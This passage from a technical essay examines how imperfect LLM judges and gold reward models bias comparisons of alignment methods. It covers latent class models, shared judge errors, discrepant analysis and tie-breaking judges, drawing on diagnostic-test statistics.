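Here $s_i$ is the quality of model $i$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply judge $k$ distinguishes between models. The method estimates both from the judges' verdicts alone. Doubling every $\gamma$ and halving every $s$ leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by convention. Reversing the sign of every $\gamma$ and every $s$ also leaves them unchanged, so the researchers require every $\gamma$ to be positive.

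In a test with eight judges of mixed quality, the estimates of $\gamma$ ranged from 3.5 for a Kimi model to 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek model. If two models differ by 0.5 in quality, the Kimi judge prefers the better one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would count their votes equally. In simulations, its intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around the wrong values.

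The method also brought rankings closer to human ones. On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models and 10 judges, its ranking correlated at 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges had equal weight. Three swaps of neighbouring models would give a correlation of 0.9955. The weighted ranking also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues regard as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, each with a margin of about ±0.21, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

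The researchers also compared the methods on the eight mixed judges, where weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison is biased towards their method, because they produced the reference ranking by running that method on the full data.

The model gives each judge a single $\gamma$, so a judge can be more or less discerning but can't favour one method's style. This inability to represent differential error is a serious limitation when comparing alignment methods. Xu and colleagues also warn that $\gamma$ measures how well a judge tracks the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is correct. If most judges overrate lists, models that write lists will get higher quality scores, and a judge that ignores lists will look undiscerning and get less weight.

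### Asking one judge many times

If three judges are enough, asking one judge the same question three times could save effort. Language models often give different answers on different runs, so the repeats might count as separate tests. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether they do, using seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times under each of three prompts. The researchers had human labels for all 250 answers but used them only to check the results.

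The repeated answers turned out to be highly correlated. If the correlation between two answers to the same question is $\rho$, then $N$ answers carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, $\rho$ was 0.71, so ten answers were worth 1.35 independent ones, and no number of repeats could be worth more than 1.41. Across all models and prompts on the easier half of the benchmark (which had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers), ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

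A standard latent class model that treats the repeats as independent estimates judges' errors poorly on such data. Zhang and Martinez fitted one in 42 settings, covering every combination of model, prompt and benchmark half. The latent class model's 95% interval for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) every time, typically by 0.31. The judges mostly gave the same verdict all ten times, and the model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy.

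Their solution is a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of being accepted. The judge can then accept one wrong answer nearly every time and another hardly ever. The model adds one unknown, the correlation $\rho$, and raises the number of repeats needed from three to five. On the easier half of the benchmark, the new 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-based value in 90% of settings, but they were about 53 percentage points wide on average, so they were not very informative.

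The new model doesn't fully remove the bias either. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, it estimated the error rate at about 0.06 on average over ten repeats. It also worked less well with weaker judges. Its estimate of the share of correct answers was off by an average of about 3 percentage points when Youden's J was above 0.8, and by 34 when J was below 0.2.

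Human labels for 10% of the items cut this error from about 12 points to 3 in the settings where J was positive. Zhang and Martinez caution that this result is too optimistic, because they chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers among them nearly matched the share in the whole sample. A team that labelled a random sample would not have that advantage.

Most gold models always give the same response the same score, so $\rho$ is one for them. Zhang and Martinez show that the error rates then cannot be identified, however many times the model scores each response. To learn about a gold model's errors without human labels, researchers need other judges.

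### Applications to alignment methods

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to policies from competing alignment methods, with the gold model as one of the judges. The closest work uses latent class models to pick the best answer from many attempts at a question. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines votes from reward models and language-model judges on whether an answer is correct, weighting each vote by the estimated reliability of its source.

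Lee, Ma and colleagues estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for every question, without using any labels. Their method usually matched or beat alternatives that used some labels. In 7 of 10 settings, the 2015 method did worse than averaging the judges' scores when they used it without adjusting for dependence between judges. They attribute this to the method's independence assumptions, which they found did not hold for their judges.

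Judges' errors also do less harm in picking answers than in comparing methods. A judge that overrates long answers may still pick a correct one from a hundred attempts, but the same bias could add several points to the win rate of a method that writes longer answers. Success at picking answers is therefore weak evidence that a latent class model would rank alignment methods correctly.

A direct test would be inexpensive because AlpacaFarm already has human win rates for policies trained with several methods. Researchers could run the gold model and at least two unrelated judges on the same responses, fit a separate latent class model for each policy, and check whether the estimated win rates are closer to the human win rates than the gold model's are.

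## When the assumptions of latent class models fail

With enough data, a latent class model recovers the judges' error rates exactly if their errors are conditionally independent. Language models often make the same mistakes, so it matters how far off the estimates are when that assumption fails.

### When two of three judges share errors

In the earlier example, three judges picked the truly preferred response in 90%, 80% and 70% of pairs. The first two agreed on 74% of pairs, so the average product of their answers was 0.48. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both judges come from the same model family. Their accuracies are unchanged, but they now agree on 86% of pairs, and the product rises to 0.72. The third judge's errors are still independent, so the other two products stay at 0.32 and 0.24. The same formula then gives $b_1 = \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.32 / 0.24}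 = 0.98$, which puts the first judge's accuracy at 99% instead of 90%.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shares errors with 2) | 90% | 99% |
| 2 (shares errors with 1) | 80% | 87% |
| 3 (independent) | 70% | 66% |

Under conditional independence, two good judges can agree more often only if they are right more often, so the model treats any extra agreement between them as higher accuracy. The third judge then disagrees often with two judges that look excellent, and the model's estimate of its accuracy falls.

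We can't detect this from the data because, with three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, the model still fits perfectly. If the product rose above 0.75, the formula would give the first judge an accuracy above 100%, but below that level every estimate looks believable.

The model's probabilities for individual pairs also become far too extreme. When judges 1 and 2 pick response A and judge 3 picks B, the estimated accuracies imply a 99.7% chance that A is better, but the real chance is 81%.

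### The latent class is whatever the judges have in common

Suppose judges 1 and 2 choose by how polished a response looks, and that people prefer the more polished response in 91% of pairs. Judge 1 picks the more polished response 99% of the time and judge 2 does so 87% of the time. Judge 1 then picks the response people prefer in $0.91 \times 0.99 + 0.09 \times 0.01$, or about 90%, of pairs. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2, and the two agree on 86% of pairs, as in the example.

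The model's estimates therefore correctly measure how well the judges recognise polish. Even the third judge's 66% is correct, because it picks the more polished response that often. But it is a mistake to interpret the latent class as human preference. With other judges, the latent class could reflect a preference for longer responses.

Spencer extends a 1988 result by Uebersax that explains when such a model makes tests look too accurate. In the simplest case there are two conditions. The test must recognise the latent class at least as well as chance, and once we know someone's latent class, their true status must tell us nothing more about the test's answer. The argument for false positives goes as follows:

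1. Some truly healthy people belong to the latent class that the model calls healthy. The test is positive for them at the false-positive rate that the model reports.
2. The other healthy people belong to the latent class that the model calls ill. The test is positive for them at least as often, by the first condition.
3. The true false-positive rate is an average of these two rates, so it can't be lower than the one the model reports.

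The same argument applies to false negatives. In the example, the answers of judges 1 and 2 depend only on polish, so both conditions hold and the model overestimates their accuracy. Judge 3 responds to what people prefer, which breaks the second condition, and the model underestimates its accuracy.

Spencer describes two datasets in which researchers could compare a latent class model with the truth. In one, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, using three differently worded questions, and checked the answers against university records. When asked directly whether they had ever received a D or an F, 26% of those who had received one said no. The model's estimate of this figure was 2%. People who hide a bad grade in one answer probably hide it in the others too, so the latent class was closer to "admits to a bad grade" than to "received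 a bad grade". The error rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had a bad grade, whereas the model's estimate would be about 45%.

The other dataset has three tests for hearing impairment, given to 666 people whose true condition the researchers also knew:

| Test | False positives, true | False positives, model | False negatives, true | False negatives, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13% | 34% | 16% |
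| 2 | 36% | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| 3 | 54% | 31% | 25% | 10% |

The model estimated a Youden's J of 0.71 for the first test, high enough for a good test, but the true J is 0.26. It also estimated the prevalence at 54% when it was 42%. For the graduates, it underestimated prevalence, so we can't assume that shared errors push an estimated win rate in a particular direction.

Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes, who published the hearing analysis, derived formulas showing how the three-test model estimates error rates from agreement among the tests. Their working paper, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005), concluded that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails, and cautioned against using the approach in practice. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), asks researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear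 clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. Researchers who use language models as judges would similarly need to define whose preference counts and explain why each judge makes its mistakes. They can supply the definition, but they know much less about the causes of the mistakes.

### How shared errors affect a ranking of methods

The earlier example of a reversed ranking shows what this can do to a comparison. People preferred method A's responses on 55% of prompts and B's on 60%, but the gold model reported 63% and 56%. Suppose a team tries to fix this by adding two judges and fitting a latent class model to each policy separately. One new judge is a relative of the gold model and has the same sensitivity and specificity on each method. The other is independent, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. With unlimited data, the result depends on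 how strongly the errors of the gold model and its relative are correlated:

| Error correlation | Estimated win rate, A | Estimated win rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 56.0% |

With no correlation, the latent class model recovers the true win rates. At a correlation of 1, the related model is a copy of the gold model, so the latent class is the gold model's label and the correction has no effect. The estimates rank A first once the correlation passes about 0.3. At 0.5, the correction reduces A's false lead from seven points to two and a half, but a team using these estimates would still choose the wrong method.

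The independent judge ranks the two methods correctly, with win rates of 53% for A and 56% for B. At a correlation of 0.5, the latent class model estimates this judge's sensitivity on A's comparisons at 0.71 instead of 0.80, and the gold model's specificity at 0.86 instead of 0.70.

### Different explanations can fit equally well

A fourth judge makes it possible to check the model. Under conditional independence, multiplying $E_{12}$ by $E_{34}$ should give the same result as multiplying $E_{13}$ by $E_{24}$, because both equal $b_1b_2b_3b_4$. Suppose the fourth judge is 80% accurate and has independent errors. The two results are then 0.173 and 0.115, so some of the judges must share errors. But the data can't tell us which ones:

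| Judge | Accuracy if 1 and 2 share errors | Accuracy if 3 and 4 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 87% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% |

Both explanations predict exactly the same frequency for every pattern of answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The correct one requires an error correlation of 0.5 between judges 1 and 2. The wrong one requires a correlation of only 0.1 between judges 3 and 4, so a researcher who preferred the explanation with the weaker dependence would choose wrongly. Adding judges of either kind doesn't help. The data can show that there are two groups of judges, but not which group follows human preference and which follows polish.

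Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found a similar problem with two standard ways of modelling shared errors. In a random-effects model, each patient has a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. In a finite mixture model, every test is correct for some clear-cut patients, and the tests err independently on the rest. According to the summary by Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) in *Latent Class Analysis*, the models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, yet with ten or fewer tests it was usually very difficult to tell statistically which model was right. Both models are plausible for judges, since some pairs of responses are obvious to everyone and others vary in difficulty.

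Researchers often look for shared errors by fitting the independence model and finding the pair of tests whose agreement it predicts worst. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this practice on simulated data from four tests. The only shared errors were between tests 1 and 2, among ill patients. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, dependence strength and test accuracy.

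The most sensitive of the three checks flagged tests 1 and 2, the pair that did share errors, in only 12.1% of datasets. It flagged tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, in 64.9%. Strengthening the dependence between tests 1 and 2 made the check flag them less often and flag tests 3 and 4 more often. A researcher who then allowed for shared errors between the flagged tests would usually model the wrong pair.

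A setting in which all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity helps explain this. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of patients, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The independence model overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2, which let it predict 86% agreement between them. It then predicted only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared in that pair.

The check did work in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. In those settings, the two accurate, independent tests agreed with each other most strongly, the model's estimates were unbiased on average, and the check found the right pair every time. By analogy, a panel of judges is safer if its most accurate members make independent errors, but without human labels, it is hard to know whether they do.

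### Whether a wrong model is better than none

The practical alternative to a latent class model is often to treat the gold model's verdicts as correct. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) compared the medical equivalents of these two approaches in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, with five tests. Four were similar blood tests with a typical sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 90%. The fifth was a culture, independent of the others, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of four patterns of dependence and fitted five models to each dataset.

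These are the results when the blood tests shared errors among infected patients only. Each figure is the share of datasets in which the model's 95% interval contained the true value:

| Quantity | Culture treated as perfect | Independence assumed | Shared errors modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture's sensitivity | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Culture's specificity | 0% | 8.3% | 96.9% |
| Blood tests' sensitivity | 89.1% | 80.4% | 95.5% |
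| Blood tests' specificity | 0% | 95.4% | 97.8% |

Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Across the four patterns of dependence, treating culture as perfect understated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, because it counted a blood test as wrong whenever that test found an infection that culture had missed.

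The advantage doesn't extend to the blood tests' sensitivity, for which treating culture as perfect gave better intervals than assuming independence did. Culture almost never gave a false positive, so the patients it identified as infected were a fair sample for measuring sensitivity. The simulated reference also had independent errors, which a gold model often doesn't have. In the example of methods A and B, the latent class estimates were never further from the truth than the gold model's figures, but they still produced the wrong ranking.

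Assuming independence did worse in the 2024 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues. It overstated the sensitivity of the two related tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points in the worst settings. The 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value in about 18% of datasets overall, but in only about 5% when the sample had 5,000 patients, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Running judges on more prompts costs little, so a team could easily end up with very precise estimates that are wrong.

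### Modelling the shared errors

If researchers know which tests share errors, they can include this in the model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, did so for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. They had results from five tests on 623 patients, and three of the tests used antibodies to detect the bacterium in a similar way. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent predicted that 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. Allowing all five tests to share errors improved the fit, but the fit checks still rejected the model. The best model allowed shared errors only among the three antibody tests, as their biology suggested, and it narrowly passed the overall fit checks. It estimated that culture, the usual reference test, detected 82% of infections.

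In Keddie and colleagues' analysis of data from 320 patients in Thailand on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, the estimated sensitivity of culture varied with the assumed dependence between tests. It was 61% assuming independence, 74% assuming the blood tests shared errors among uninfected patients, and 67% assuming they shared errors among both infected and uninfected patients. The last model fitted best, but its 95% interval, 57% to 79%, includes the other two estimates.

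There are different ways to model dependence between tests. A latent trait model, a type of random-effects model, uses one hidden characteristic that affects each test to a different degree. A multivariate probit model gives every pair of tests its own correlation. For five tests, that means estimating ten correlations within each group of patients. The latent trait model represents all ten with five numbers.

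Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared the two models on simulated data. The table shows the typical error in sensitivity plus the typical error in specificity, in percentage points, when the correlations varied widely between pairs and the tests detected 55% to 70% of cases:

| Model | 300 patients | 3,000 patients |
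|---|---|---|
| Probit, best version | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Independence assumed | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Latent trait | 11.1 to 12.4 | 13.3 to 13.7 |

With 3,000 patients, the latent trait model did worse than a model that ignored the dependence between tests, and worse than it did with 300. Its structure couldn't match the real pattern of correlations, so with more data it converged more tightly on a wrong answer. It did much better when the simulated data followed its structure and the tests had moderate sensitivity. The best probit version also relied on suitable assumptions about the correlations. When most tests detected nearly all cases, the dependence mattered less because there were few cases that more than one test could miss.

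Log-linear models are a third option. For each pair of related tests, they add a term that raises or lowers the odds of the two agreeing. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues tested them in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), using simulations based on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis and melioidosis. When the models included the right pairs, they had clearly less bias than the independence model. They still needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis simulations with 2,000 patients, even the model that had generated the data overstated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 points on average.

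In the HIV simulations, the independence model fitted the data poorly, yet its estimates were unbiased, probably because most of the tests were so accurate. Checking fit can therefore give false positives as well as false negatives for biased estimates.

The team also tried including a term for every pair of tests, with priors that shrink unnecessary terms towards zero, so that researchers wouldn't need to know which tests were related. This worked reasonably well when the models allowed shared errors only among ill patients. When they allowed shared errors among healthy patients too, 22% of the models failed to converge, including about half of those at the largest sample size.

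Comparisons of alignment methods resemble this harder case. A judge that overrates long answers makes mistakes both when people prefer the policy's response and when they prefer the baseline's, so researchers have to allow for shared errors in both groups. With five judges and a term for each pair of judges in each group, the model has 31 unknowns and the data provide 31 free frequencies, so none are left over to check the model. With four judges, there are 21 unknowns and only 15 free frequencies.

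### Dependence models for language models as judges

Researchers have also built dependence models specifically for LLM judges. Some use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Here the judges' votes play the role of the atoms. Write each vote $y_j$ as +1 for response A and −1 for B, and the truth $x$ in the same way. A simple version gives the probability of a set of votes as

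$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j\,y_j\,x + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\,y_j\,y_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ measures how strongly judge $j$'s vote follows the truth, and $c_{jk}$ measures how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote alike for other reasons. If every $c_{jk}$ is zero, the judges are conditionally independent. The formula is a special case of the log-linear model in which the pair terms are the same whichever response is better.

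In this version, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, but the weights change. These are the weights for the original three judges, measured as the amount each vote adds to the log-odds of a response being better, when A and B are equally likely to be better at the start:

| Judge | True accuracy | Weight if errors were independent | Weight with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
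| 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Judge 2 is more accurate than judge 3, but its vote counts for less than a third as much because it mostly repeats judge 1's.

Work on Ising models for judges has found that shared errors can mislead a vote that assumes judges err independently, however many judges take part. In a hypothetical panel, five-sixths of the judges each pick the more polished response 80% of the time, and the rest each pick the response humans prefer 70% of the time. On the 9% of pairs where humans prefer the less polished response, most of the panel votes for the wrong one. As the panel grows in these proportions, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 91% but never exceeds it. A vote that counted only the judges who follow human preference would approach 100%.

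To find those judges, however, a researcher has to know which group is which, and can't tell from the votes alone. A researcher using an Ising model can weight the judges correctly only by already knowing the couplings or by estimating them under a further assumption, such as that most pairs of judges share no errors.

CARE, a confounder-aware method for combining judges' scores, takes a different approach. It treats each score as a mixture of the response's quality and one or more confounders, such as length, that affect several judges at once. In simplified form, judge $j$'s score is

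$$s_j = a_j \times \text{quality} + b_j \times \text{confounder} + \text{noise}$$

For example, a judge with a large $b_j$ is strongly influenced by length, and separating that influence from quality lets researchers rank responses by quality alone. This is useful here because a preference for longer responses is the kind of shared error most likely to favour one alignment method over another.

But the equation makes the same predictions if we swap the names "quality" and "confounder". Any method of this kind therefore needs an extra assumption to decide which hidden factor is quality. One option is to assume that judges respond to quality more strongly, or more consistently, than to anything else. This is reasonable when the confounder affects only some judges, but riskier for something like bold type, which most of the judges tested by Zhang and colleagues strongly favoured.

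Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the confounder directly. Length is easy to count, though a confident tone is harder to measure. Researchers can check how much each judge's scores depend on length, but they still have to decide how much of that dependence is an error, since people also tend to prefer somewhat longer answers.

### Trusted labels on a subset

A small number of trusted labels can supply the information that the judges' votes lack. In the four-judge example, two explanations fitted the votes equally well, and even millions more unlabelled pairs would not be enough to choose between them. If judges 1 and 2 share errors, judge 1 is 90% accurate and will disagree with people on about 10 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. If judges 3 and 4 share errors, judge 1 is 99% accurate and will disagree on about one. A hundred human labels would therefore nearly always be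 enough to choose between the two explanations.

The labels can go directly into the latent class model. When a person has judged a prompt, the researchers keep only the likelihood term that matches the person's answer.

Albert and Dodd proposed this remedy in a follow-up to their 2004 paper. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, they found that knowing the true status of even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues point out that all six tests in Albert and Dodd's simulations had the same sensitivity and specificity. Koukounari's team tried the remedy with more varied tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and concluded that trusted results on some patients are necessary when the disease is rare.

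Cerullo and colleagues inspected the study's code and found a mistake in the random-effects model. The model's hidden characteristic varied between tests on the same patient, so it couldn't represent errors the tests shared. This model's results are therefore impossible to interpret, but the criticism doesn't apply to the other two models.

The labelled prompts need to be a random sample of all prompts, including those on which all the judges agree. In the three-judge example, judges 1 and 2 are both wrong on 8% of pairs, compared with 2% if their errors were independent. They agree on those pairs, so a team that had people label only the pairs on which these two judges disagree would never see their shared mistakes.

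As with the earlier corrections, each policy needs its own labels. A team can use the same labels for prediction-powered inference, which doesn't depend on how the judges' errors are related. The latent class model may give a narrower interval, especially with several judges, but only if its assumptions about how those errors are related are roughly right. If the model's estimate falls well outside the interval from prediction-powered inference, the team has good reason to distrust the model.

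## Panels, tie-breaking judges and human labels as the reference

Latent class models are meant to compensate for a bad reference. Researchers can also try to build a better one by combining several imperfect judges or by collecting human labels.

### Combining tests by a fixed rule

A composite reference standard combines the results of several tests using a rule that researchers set in advance. For example, they might count a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive, or if at least two of six are. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) found six studies that had established a new reference standard for a particular condition, and five of them used a composite.

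The obvious way to combine judges that compare two responses is a majority vote. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If two of the judges are copies of each other, they always outvote the third, and the majority is right on only 80%. If the errors of those two instead have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right on 84.8%.

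A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge on the panel. With one judge at 90% accuracy and two at 70%, the majority is right on 86.8% of pairs, even if the judges' errors are independent.

The "either positive" rule suits tests like culture, which miss infections but rarely give false positives. It would work badly for comparing responses. If two independent judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, counting a win whenever either one prefers the policy's response raises sensitivity to 0.96 but lowers specificity to 0.64. A policy with a true win rate of 60% would then have a measured win rate of 72%.

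The composite should leave out the test under evaluation to avoid incorporation bias, and the FDA guidance rejects composites that include it. Researchers don't always follow this rule. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of genetic tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, lists a 2014 study that compared four tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two of those tests were positive.

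A panel that scores policies should leave out the gold model for a similar reason, since the methods learned from its labels. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the gold model overrated method A's confident tone. Suppose a team adds judges with independent errors and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 on both methods:

| Reference | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.0% | 60.0% |
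| Gold model alone | 63.0% | 56.0% |
| Majority of the gold model and two new judges | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Majority of three new judges | 54.0% | 57.9% |

Both panels rank B first, but B leads by less than one point when the gold model is on the panel and by four points when it is not. If the two new judges were copies of the gold model, the panel would put A seven points ahead, just as the gold model does.

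### Checking only the disagreements

A composite can be expensive because every patient may need several tests. Discrepant analysis is a cheaper alternative:

1. Researchers give everyone the index test and an imperfect reference test.
2. Where the two disagree, they use a third test, the resolver.
3. They replace the reference's result with the resolver's in those cases, and assume that all the other results are correct.

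The trouble is that nobody checks the cases in which both tests made the same mistake. Suppose a reward model and a gold model are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. People settle the disagreements and, to keep the example simple, never make a mistake:

| Pairs | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (not checked) | 640 | 720 | 800 |
| Only the reward model right (checked) | 160 | 80 | 0 |
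| Only the gold model right (checked) | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong (not checked) | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Reward model's accuracy by discrepant analysis | 84% | 92% | 100% |

The reward model's true accuracy is 80% in every column. Discrepant analysis gives it credit for every pair that both models got wrong.

If the errors are independent, the two models agree on only 68% of pairs, and discrepant analysis gives an estimate of 84%, which is much closer to the truth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the raw agreement is already too high at 84%, and discrepant analysis raises it to 92%.

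### The dispute over chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, laboratories began to test for chlamydia by copying the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect. As with the throat swabs in Darwin, these tests found infections that culture missed, so many researchers turned to discrepant analysis. Hadgu was an early critic of the method in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996).

Some researchers defended the technique, arguing that its estimates of specificity had little bias and were usually closer to the truth than those based on culture. Hadgu replied in *Discrepant analysis* (1999) with a published example in which he found overestimates large enough to matter to doctors. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who is ill, and called the technique "unscientific".

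An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose 5% of people are infected. The new test detects 90% of infections and gives false positives for 2% of healthy people. Culture detects 70% of infections and gives no false positives. The two tests miss infections independently.

| How researchers judge the new test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results counted as real infections |
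|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 90.0% | 98.0% | 70% |
| Against culture | 90.0% | 96.6% | 49% |
| Discrepant analysis, perfect resolver | 92.8% | 98.0% | 70% |
| Discrepant analysis, resolver repeats most of the new test's false positives | 94.5% | 99.6% | 94% |

With a perfect resolver, discrepant analysis estimates specificity almost exactly, as its defenders said. In the last row, the resolver confirms 150 of every 190 false positives. The estimated specificity is only 1.6 points too high, but a doctor would think a positive result was right 94% of the time when the real figure is 70%.

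The last row is a realistic worry because the resolver often works in much the same way as the new test. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* settled 52 disagreements between DNA tests with a third DNA test on the same extracted DNA, so contamination during extraction could have caused errors in more than one test. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* settled disputed cases by taking the majority result of three tests, including the new one, as the truth.

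Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, illustrate the effect with 324 real specimens. The index test was an older chlamydia test that detects the bacterium's proteins. PCR, a DNA test, served as the resolver in discrepant analysis and as part of the composite:

| Reference | Infections counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
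| Culture | 23 | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Composite (culture or PCR positive) | 29 | 82.8% | 99.0% |

Two specimens were positive on PCR but negative on both culture and the index test. The composite counted these as missed infections, but discrepant analysis never checked them. The composite also counted one specimen as an infection that was positive on culture but negative on PCR. PCR may have been wrong about some of these specimens, and with so few infections the sensitivities are imprecise. Even so, changing only the reference moved the sensitivity estimate by almost ten points.

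### Sampling the agreements too

The remedy is to also send the resolver a random sample of the agreements. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, the reward model and the gold model agreed on 840 pairs. If people checked a random 100 of these, they would find that both models were wrong on about 14. That suggests about 120 such pairs in total, and subtracting them lowers the estimate from 92% to the true 80%.

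The FDA guidance requires a sample of this kind before it accepts estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it requires the resolver to be a proper reference standard. Rutjes and colleagues consider the correction adequate only if the resolver is nearly perfect, which is rare. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues want more research on whether such designs remove enough of the bias.

The same issue arises when a team scores policies with a gold model and a second judge, then pays people to decide only the prompts on which the two differ. This seems a sensible use of a small budget. Here is what would happen to methods A and B if the second judge had the same error rates as the gold model on each method and people made no mistakes:

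| Reference | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every prompt | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Gold model alone | 63.0% | 56.0% |
| People judge the disagreements, independent errors | 58.5% | 59.2% |
| People judge the disagreements, error correlation of 0.5 | 60.8% | 57.6% |

In the last row, people would have judged about 300 disputed prompts out of 2,000, and the worse method would still be ahead. The team could describe this result as checked by humans, which would be an understandable mistake.

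Having people also label a random sample of the prompts on which the two judges agree removes the bias. This is equivalent to using prediction-powered inference separately on disputed and undisputed prompts. For method A, if people labeled all 144 disputed prompts and 200 undisputed ones, the 95% margin of error would be about ±4.9 points, compared with ±5.3 points if they labeled 344 prompts chosen at random and no gold model was used. The gain is small because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the undisputed prompts.

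### A fair umpire

Researchers often need to know only which of two tests is better, not how accurate each one is. They can then check only the cases on which the tests disagree, because the other cases add equally to both scores. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) recommend settling disagreements between the new and current tests with a "fair umpire", a test that can be imperfect but must not favour either of them. The umpire can also be a later event, such as whether the patient responds to treatment.

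A tie-breaking judge's fairness can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose reward models X and Y disagree on 1,000 pairs, and X is right on 400 of them and Y on 600. A fair judge that is right 60% of the time, whichever model is right, agrees with Y on 520 pairs and so correctly ranks Y higher. Suppose another judge shares X's errors, and is right on 95% of the pairs that X got right but only 65% of those that Y got right. It is right on 77% of the pairs overall, yet it agrees with X on 590 of them and so ranks the worse model higher.

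The fair umpire in this example is weak, so a researcher would need about 5,000 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting Y's lead.

Glasziou and colleagues' reasoning about medical tests also applies to comparing alignment methods. The two methods are the rivals, and a fair umpire is a judge whose mistakes don't favour either method's responses.

The cheapest tie-breaking judge is a language model from a different family than the gold model. It would probably share fewer errors with the gold model than a model from the same family would, but it could still have a common bias, such as a preference for bold type. A team could test the judge by rewriting the same answers in each method's style without changing their content. A fair judge would choose each style about half the time, unless people prefer one of them.

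Tasks with checkable answers are a stronger option. Scores from a mathematics answer key or a set of software tests don't depend on how confident the answer sounds. But such tasks cover only part of what models are used for, and a method that does better at mathematics may not be better at giving advice. For other tasks, the reference might be a practical outcome, such as whether someone who followed the model's instructions managed to repair a bicycle. These outcomes are slow to collect. User ratings given straight after reading the answer are easier to get, but a confident wrong answer could be rated highly.

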